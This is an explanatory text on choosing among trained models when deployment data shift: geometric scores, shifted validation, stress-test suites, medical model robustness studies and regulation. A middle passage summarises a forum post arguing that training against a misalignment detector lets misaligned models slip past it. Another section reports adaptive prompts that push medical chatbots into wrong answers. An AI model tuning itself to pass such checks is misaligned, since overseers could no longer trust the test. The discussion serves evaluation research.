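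The activity score did about as well as validation on the molecules, where validation already worked. On the hydrophobic-core task it gained about 0.1 of a possible 2.3, and sharpness did clearly worse than a random pick. Ranking the candidates by validation loss and activity together gave significantly worse results on that task, with a median error of 23.49. The activity score's advantage on the amylase task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

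The direction of the relationship also changed between tasks. Among hydrophobic-core networks of the same size, sharper ones did better in deployment, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between sharpness and loss. For fat solubility, the correlation was −0.05. A developer without shifted data would not know whether to prefer a flat network, a sharp one or neither.

Before inactive networks were removed, the activity score beat validation in all 20 replications on the amylase task and lowered the median error by about 1.4, but most of the networks it selected had collapsed. A hidden unit in these networks outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every example is called dead. When nearly all the units are dead, the network gives almost the same answer for every protein. Such a network has very low activity and sharpness, so it ranks well on both scores.

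The median network chosen by activity had 99.8% dead units. Its squared error was 1.145, lower than the 2.54 of the network chosen by validation, but the same as always predicting the average of the training data. It could not distinguish good proteins from bad ones, which is the purpose of the model.

Removing only the networks with constant predictions did not solve the problem. The activity score then picked networks with about 96% dead units, whose predictions varied by around 0.00001. The advantage shrank to about 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant only after Nagarsekar and colleagues removed all networks with more than half their units dead. They chose this threshold after seeing the amylase result, so they treat the filtered analysis as a diagnostic. They recommend checking for collapse whenever a rule rewards low activity, low complexity or low curvature.

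Like the constant networks on the amylase task, the untrained networks on Office-Home have excellent scores because they have learned almost nothing. Requiring good ID performance guards against selecting either kind. On the amylase task, none of the rules that combined a geometric score with validation loss selected a constant network.

Geometric scores may still be useful when there are no validation data. Nagarsekar and colleagues added the validation examples to the training set and chose networks by training loss, with or without the activity score. Including the score lowered the median deployment error in all four tasks, for instance from 0.543 to 0.507 for fat solubility. They did not test whether these differences were significant.

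These findings do not refute TopoGeoScore, which measures something else. Hazratian and colleagues ranked checkpoints of an image classifier by the arrangement of its features, while Nagarsekar and colleagues ranked small networks with different settings by activity and sharpness on regression tasks. Good results on CIFAR-10 are also no reason to expect the same method to work on proteins. A fair test would apply both kinds of score and ordinary validation to the same candidates.

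### Constructing a shifted validation set

A developer can also keep accuracy as the score and change the validation data. In 2023, Lu and colleagues proposed building a shifted validation set with mixup, which blends pairs of existing images. Another approach is to group the available data into clusters of similar examples and hold out whole clusters for validation.

Chemists do this by grouping molecules that share a core structure, or scaffold. Two of Nagarsekar and colleagues' experiments on fat solubility can be roughly compared because the test molecules in both had unfamiliar scaffolds. When the validation molecules also had unfamiliar scaffolds, the chosen network's squared error was typically 0.011 higher than the best candidate's. When the validation molecules were a random sample from the training pool, the difference was 0.009. In both experiments, a network picked at random had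 an error about 0.04 higher than the one chosen by validation. Grouping by scaffold therefore had no visible advantage, but ordinary validation already ranked these candidates well, so there was little room for improvement.

Making validation and deployment differ in difficulty does not necessarily change the ranking either. In the drug-response task, the same team moved examples that were hard for every network into the deployment set and easier ones into the validation set, expecting this to disrupt model selection. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one replication and 0.71 in another, because much the same examples were hard for all the networks. The team built the split from the networks' errors, so the result does not show how well selection works in practice. It does suggest that filling a validation set with harder examples may not change which network scores best on it.

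A third source of validation data is the internet. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, which left none for validation, so they retrieved more images of each class from a large public collection. These differ in style from the training images, and some show the wrong object, such as a yellow umbrella returned by a search for "lemon".

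Selecting a checkpoint by its accuracy on the retrieved images alone worked badly. Fine-tuning on the 16 images per class steadily lowered that accuracy, so the original CLIP network, with no fine-tuning, scored highest. Accuracy on the training images kept rising, which favoured the last checkpoint. The best checkpoints on the real test sets came after three to seven passes through the training data.

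Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two accuracies. For each checkpoint, let G be its training accuracy minus the lowest training accuracy of any checkpoint, and let P be its accuracy on the retrieved images minus the lowest such accuracy. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2GP / (G + P)

A checkpoint with G = 20 and P = 1 scores 1.9, while one with G = 12 and P = 6 scores 8.0, so a large gain on the training images cannot make up for losing almost everything on the retrieved ones. The checkpoint selected using this score, taken after three passes, reached 72.6% on ordinary ImageNet test images and averaged 60.9% on four shifted test sets, which included sketches and other artwork.

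Researchers can use the same score to choose settings. Wang and colleagues used it to decide how many of the network's top layers to fine-tune, and settled on four. That network reached 73.4% on ordinary images and 61.8% on the shifted sets. No other number of layers they tried, from one to eleven, did noticeably better on either measure. Fine-tuning eleven layers gave 72.8% and 60.9%.

The formula also assumes that fine-tuning will help in deployment. The original network has the lowest training accuracy, so its G and its score are both zero, however well it does on the retrieved images. This avoids the failure of the simpler rule, but choosing by this score can never mean keeping the original network, even when fine-tuning would make it worse in deployment.

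## Stress-test suites before high-stakes deployment

Scores based on calibration or feature geometry are computed the same way for every application. D'Amour and colleagues recommend choosing among runs with equal in-distribution (ID) scores by what the particular application requires. A developer lists the required behaviours, builds a stress test for each, applies all the tests to several such runs, and deploys one that meets the requirements.

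Testing several runs also shows whether choosing among them can help. If every run passes a test, the choice of seed probably doesn't matter for that requirement. If every run fails, the developer has to change the training data or the method. Changing the seed produces only part of the possible variation. Routine choices such as the learning rate or batch size can also change a model's behaviour without changing its ID score, so it makes sense to repeat the tests after any change to the training code.

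D'Amour and colleagues would rather see good methods for building tests than a standard set of benchmarks, because requirements depend on where and how people will use the model.

### A suite for a retinal screening model

The following stress-test suite is hypothetical. A developer has ten training runs of a network for deciding whether to refer a diabetic patient to an eye specialist. All ten detect about 90% of disease cases in held-out photographs from the training clinics. The new clinics use a camera not represented in the training data, as in D'Amour and colleagues' retinal experiment.

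| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detect disease with the new camera | 400 diseased eyes | Refers at least 352 (88%) |
| Avoid needless referrals | 1,000 healthy eyes, same camera | Refers at most 120 (12%) |
| Work for every age group | The same diseased eyes, at least 100 per group | No group more than 8 points below the average |
| Give repeatable decisions | 500 eyes photographed twice in one visit | At most 25 decisions change |
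| Ignore harmless image changes | 500 photographs with slight rotation, blur or brightness changes | At most 25 decisions change |
| Defer on unusable photographs | 200 photographs that specialists could not grade | Sends at least 190 to a person |

Developers can take some image changes from existing test suites. *MedFM-Robust* (2026), a suite for medical image models, has 12 basic changes of three types: noise, degradation such as blur, and geometric changes such as rotation. It applies them at five levels of severity and adds artifacts specific to each kind of image, such as stain variations for tissue slides.

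The pass marks have to allow for sampling error. If the lowest sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes referred) that the clinics can accept is somewhat above 85%, a pass mark of exactly 85% would be too low, because a run with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about half the time. If the pass mark is 352 of 400 diseased eyes referred, that run passes about 5% of the time, and a run with a true sensitivity of 90% passes about 92% of the time.

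A long suite can also reject too many good runs. A good run with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests has a 74% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 90% would require each test to pass good runs about 98% of the time, which requires more images or looser pass marks.

Whether a model passes also depends on the measure. In *From ABCD to AI* (2026), general-purpose models that screened photographs for melanoma had AUCs of 0.745 to 0.798, but the most sensitive one detected only 52% of the melanomas. A sensitivity threshold like the one in the table would have rejected all of these models, but an AUC threshold might not have.

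Finally, the developer needs to test the chosen run on photographs of other patients, preferably from another clinic with the new camera. These photographs must not be used to choose the run. If the run fails, testing the runner-up on the same photographs would not provide independent evidence.

### Using the suite as a pass mark or a ranking

A developer can accept any run that passes the suite or rank all the runs and take the best. Suppose that 70% of runs are sound, meaning that they would behave acceptably in deployment, and that sound runs pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. Then 63% of all runs are sound and pass, and 6% are unsound and pass, so the probability that a passing run is sound is

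0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06) = 91%

The developer needs to train 1.4 runs on average to get one that passes. A stricter suite that passes 60% of sound runs and 2% of unsound ones would raise the probability that a passing run is sound to 99%, but the developer would have to train 2.3 runs on average.

Ranking runs can raise the average score more than applying a pass mark. In the earlier example, where validation and deployment scores had a correlation of 0.6 and the spread was 3 points, taking the best of ten runs gained 2.8 points. A pass mark that admits the top 70% of scores would gain only about 0.9 points.

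However, a ranking always puts some run first, even if all ten are unsafe. It also requires a way to combine the test scores. If the developer averages them, a good score on blurred images can offset missed disease in images from the new camera. Stress tests often correlate too weakly for one result to stand in for another. A reasonable compromise is to apply the pass marks first, then rank the remaining runs on the most important measure. The developer could also average the predictions of only the runs that pass, which would meet D'Amour and colleagues' objection to averaging.

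In practice, nobody knows the exact pass rates. *Calibrating alignment evals*, an online essay about AI safety tests, points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if a test detects 60% of bad models than if it detects 99%. In the example above, a passing run would have an 84% chance of being sound with the 60% test and a 99.5% chance with the 99% test.

A team can estimate the detection rate by deliberately training flawed models, for instance on data in which nearly all the diseased eyes come from one camera. The estimate is rough. If two of ten flawed models pass, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 3% to 56%, and real defects may be harder to detect than deliberate ones.

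### Retraining until a run passes

If a run fails, the developer can train another with a new seed and repeat until one passes. This does not change the 91% as long as the runs are independent and the developer learns nothing from the failures, because the accepted run is still a random draw from the runs that pass.

Tuning a model against the suite can make a pass weaker evidence that the model is sound. A developer might add the test photographs to the training data or adjust the settings until the failures disappear. If this made every run pass without making any more of them sound, a passing run would have only a 70% chance of being sound, the same as before testing. If it instead raised the pass rate to 60% for unsound runs and 100% for sound ones, that chance would be about 80%.

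The 2025 forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* applies this distinction to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In its example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Discarding each model that fails and trying another random idea until one passes gives a 50% chance of an aligned model. If training instead penalizes failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, the chance would stay near 10%, according to the post. That figure is a judgement about how training would behave, while the 50% follows from the assumptions.

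The post includes two caveats. Ordinary validation falls between these cases, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. A weak test also helps little. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

One reader objected that training ideas may succeed or fail together. Repeated training runs have the same problem, because in a conflict they all share the same defect. The table gives the probability that the accepted run is sound for two pipelines. In the first, each run independently has a 70% chance of being sound. In the second, there is a 70% chance that all the runs are sound and a 30% chance that none are.

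| First run to pass | Soundness varies between runs | All runs are sound or none are |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 91% |
| Second | 91% | 57% |
| Third | 91% | 14% |

In the last column, each failure is evidence against the whole pipeline, because a sound pipeline is very unlikely to fail twice in a row. Developers should report how many runs failed before one passed, since an unsound pipeline can eventually pass by luck.

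Some training on the tested behaviour is reasonable. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are better reserved for testing. The retinal developer could train on blurred photographs, which may teach the network to cope with blur, and keep the repeated photographs and the new camera for testing.

### Why the winning score is too high

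Even when runs are independent, the best score in a ranking overstates how good the winner is, because the winner comes first partly through luck. In the earlier retinal calculation, ten runs had a true spread of 1 point, and each score on 287 shared images had an independent error of about 1.2 points. The winner would score about 2.4 points above the average but would truly be only 1.0 point better than average.

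Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose among several valid analyses. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) considers an investigator who reports the analysis with the smallest estimated standard error. In small samples, a nominal 95% confidence interval then contains the true value about 92% of the time with four candidate analyses and 89% with 16. The bias is smaller in larger samples. For model selection, evaluating the chosen model on fresh data solves the problem, because luck on the images used to choose it does not carry over to new ones.

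When fresh data are scarce, a developer can limit how much each test reveals. Suppose there are M possible models that the developer might submit to a test of n images. With probability at least 1 − α, every measured accuracy is within this margin of the true one:

√( ln(2M/α) / (2n) )

For one model fixed in advance and 2,000 images, the margin of error is 3.0 points at 95% confidence. If the developer may submit up to ten models, receives only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, each new model can depend only on the previous ones having failed, so there are ten possible models and the margin is 3.9 points. If the developer instead receives exact scores, each of the nine earlier scores can take 2,001 values, so the tenth model could be any of 2,001⁹ and the margin grows to about 13 points. Ordinary development is unlikely to approach this worst case, but the calculation shows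 why a test server should reveal no more than necessary.

In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which allows more queries. The developer keeps one set open and another hidden, and for each query a program compares the scores on both. If the scores are close, the program returns the one from the open set, which reveals very little about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the hidden set's score with added noise. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the developer has to replace the hidden set. The method is a poor fit for a few hundred photographs, because the noise could easily hide a difference of one or two points between runs.

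### Stress tests of medical image models

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested networks that distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. The networks performed about as well as dermatologists by the usual measures. The researchers propose that a model for clinical use should separate the diagnoses well in the target population, have well-calibrated confidence, and give consistent results when the photograph varies in ordinary ways.

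Their main network did poorly on the last two. One set of lesions from remote consultations included 79 with several photographs from the same visit. For 24 of these (30%), the network's decision depended on which photograph it received. Rotating or flipping the image, or changing its brightness or contrast, altered the decision for 16 of 101 lesions, even though training had included such changes. Across the test sets, these edits led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. The network was also overconfident. Its validation results implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

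Repeated photographs caused inconsistent decisions about twice as often as the artificial edits, so a suite of only edited images could be too lenient. Young and colleagues found similar results for their other networks, which they trained on different data. A strict pass mark would probably have rejected them all, and there is no sign that choosing among them would have helped.

More realistic image changes might make better tests than simple edits such as blur. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to change the apparent scanner or the patient's recorded sex in an image while largely preserving the anatomy. They compared each classifier's change in performance on these synthetic images with its change on real images from the other scanner or sex. For chest X-rays from Philips scanners,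 estimates from the synthetic images were off by 0.017 in average precision, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for simple edits.

The synthetic images also ranked the results better. Stammel and colleagues measured this by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. But they pooled results from different shifts, and τ can be high just because a test ranks the shifts correctly by difficulty. The last column gives the expected τ for a test that separates the shifts perfectly and orders the classifiers within each at random.

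| Shift | Best simple edit | Synthetic images | Separating the shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Recorded sex | 0.36 at most | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| X-ray scanner and sex | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Mammography scanner | Lower than synthetic | 0.53 | 0.69 |

For example, the X-ray scanner experiment has nine classifiers in each of two directions, which makes 153 pairs, and 81 of these compare different directions. Separating the directions alone therefore gives 81/153, or 0.53. The scanner results could be this high even if synthetic images couldn't rank classifiers on the same scanner. The results for recorded sex suggest that they can to some extent, but the classifiers had three different architectures, so even these results don't show that synthetic images can rank runs that differ only in their seed.

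The method needs images from the target scanner to train the generative model, but not diagnostic labels for them. It can therefore reduce the labelling needed for a known scanner, but it cannot simulate a scanner without images from it. Stammel and colleagues leave radiologists' assessment of the synthetic images to future work.

### Stress tests of medical language models

Hospitals and patients usually receive a finished language model and cannot choose among its training runs, so outside researchers' stress tests serve more as pass-or-fail checks than as a way to select a run. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models medical questions that came with images. GPT-5's accuracy on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 80.9% to 67.6% without the images. On 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image,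 it still scored 37.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions because it often declined to answer, which is arguably the better behaviour.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions so that a different answer became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the drop may come from harder images. The test is still useful because a model that relies properly on the image should change its answer when the image changes.

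*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested 60 clinician-written cases, each under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care.

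Newer models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), which covers respiratory questions. The recommendation was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. The two studies used different cases, so the difference between their results does not measure progress. Each model also had only 50 high-risk responses, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is four responses.

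An adaptive test can produce much higher failure rates than a fixed one. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used a program that changes a question for up to five rounds, stopping when the model gives a wrong answer. Across the models tested, a median of 94% of initially correct answers became wrong. This figure depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of causing a wrong answer, five attempts would cause at least one 92% of the time. The result shows that failures are easy to find, but it does not estimate how often patients would encounter them.

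Many of these tests also differ from ordinary medical use. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in practice. They judged the scenarios in an earlier version of Pan and colleagues' study implausible. Deliberately misleading prompts can still reveal security problems, but a developer who ranks models by them may not choose the best one for honest patients.

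### Building clinicians' expectations into the model

A developer can also build a requirement into training so that every run meets it. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this for a model that combines many decision trees to predict ten-year survival after prostate-cancer treatment. They used the records of 85,432 patients.

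Clinicians expect a higher cancer stage to mean lower survival when everything else is equal. Vallon and colleagues trained an ordinary model on more than 68,000 patients, but its predictions did not always follow this pattern. They surveyed five clinicians and, after further discussion with one of them, listed nine features that should only lower predicted survival as they increase, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses. They then trained a second model that was constrained to follow this pattern for all nine features. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

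They repeated the comparison 300 times at each of 18 smaller training sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients and made little difference with more. Reversing them, so that a higher stage had to mean better survival, lowered performance at every size. The data therefore rule out some constraints, but not the ones the clinicians wanted. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' expectation that a requirement need not lower ID accuracy. However, the patients came from one national database, so the study does not show that the constraints help under a shift.

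Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognize the constrained model. For 216 patients, six clinicians compared charts of the features behind each model's prediction and picked the prediction they thought was better. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance, though they chose it more often when the models' explanations differed more. Each model was trained on only 400 patients, and only one clinician reviewed each case. Even so, asking clinicians to state their expectations before training worked better than asking them to choose between finished models.

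### Coverage, cost and small samples

A suite can't test for a failure nobody has thought of, and this is the most serious objection to using one. In the invented example, suppose half of the unsound runs have a defect outside the suite's coverage and pass as often as sound runs. The probability that a passing run is sound then falls from 91% to 79%. This is still better than the 70% before testing, so an incomplete suite can be worth using, but a developer who believed the 91% figure would be overconfident. Records of past failures and interviews with the people who will use the model can improve coverage, and monitoring after deployment can reveal defects that the next version of the suite should test for.

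There is also no agreement on what a suite has to include, as *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (2025) notes in a guide to validating diagnostic systems. Two developers could therefore both report that their models passed stress tests, even though the tests were very different.

Most of the work is in collecting and grading the data. If one eye in ten is diseased, finding 400 diseased eyes takes about 4,000 photographs from the new camera, and specialists have to grade them. The tests with repeated or edited photographs take less work because they check whether a decision stays the same, which requires no diagnosis. Extra training runs are practical when they only fine-tune an existing model, but much less so when the important differences arise in pretraining, as some did in the BERT experiment.

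Small samples are hardest to avoid for rare but serious errors. If a run misses none of n cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of sight-threatening cases, a developer would need about 300 such cases with no misses. A report should therefore give the confidence interval as well as stating that the model passed.

Averaging several runs can reduce the need to choose among them. Sanchez and colleagues collected estimates of how much the AUC of medical models varies between seeds. For one lung-scan classifier, the standard deviation was 0.024 for single networks and 0.005 for ensembles. These figures come from a test set of only 91 cases.

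### Reporting standards and regulation

D'Amour and colleagues noted in 2020 that some medical reporting standards already called for tests on shifted data. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should describe how they built and tuned the model and report its performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients. Because it is a checklist for publications, it makes weak testing easier to notice but does not set a minimum standard that a model must meet.

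The US Food and Drug Administration's principles for machine learning in medical devices call for test data independent of the training data and for testing under clinically relevant conditions. The agency also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to a device, such as retraining. The plan must specify how the manufacturer will test each change and what results are acceptable. Such a plan resembles a stress-test suite with pass marks, so a record of how many retrained models failed before one passed would be useful.

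The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds defined in advance, and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It also supports keeping the final test separate, because it distinguishes validation data, which developers may use for tuning, from test data, which provide an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

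None of these three frameworks includes a rule for choosing among training runs with equal scores, so a developer could report a model's performance properly and test it on independent data, yet still have picked the run arbitrarily. According to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, even a tool with regulatory clearance needs local checks of its decision threshold, patient mix and scanners to maintain its performance.
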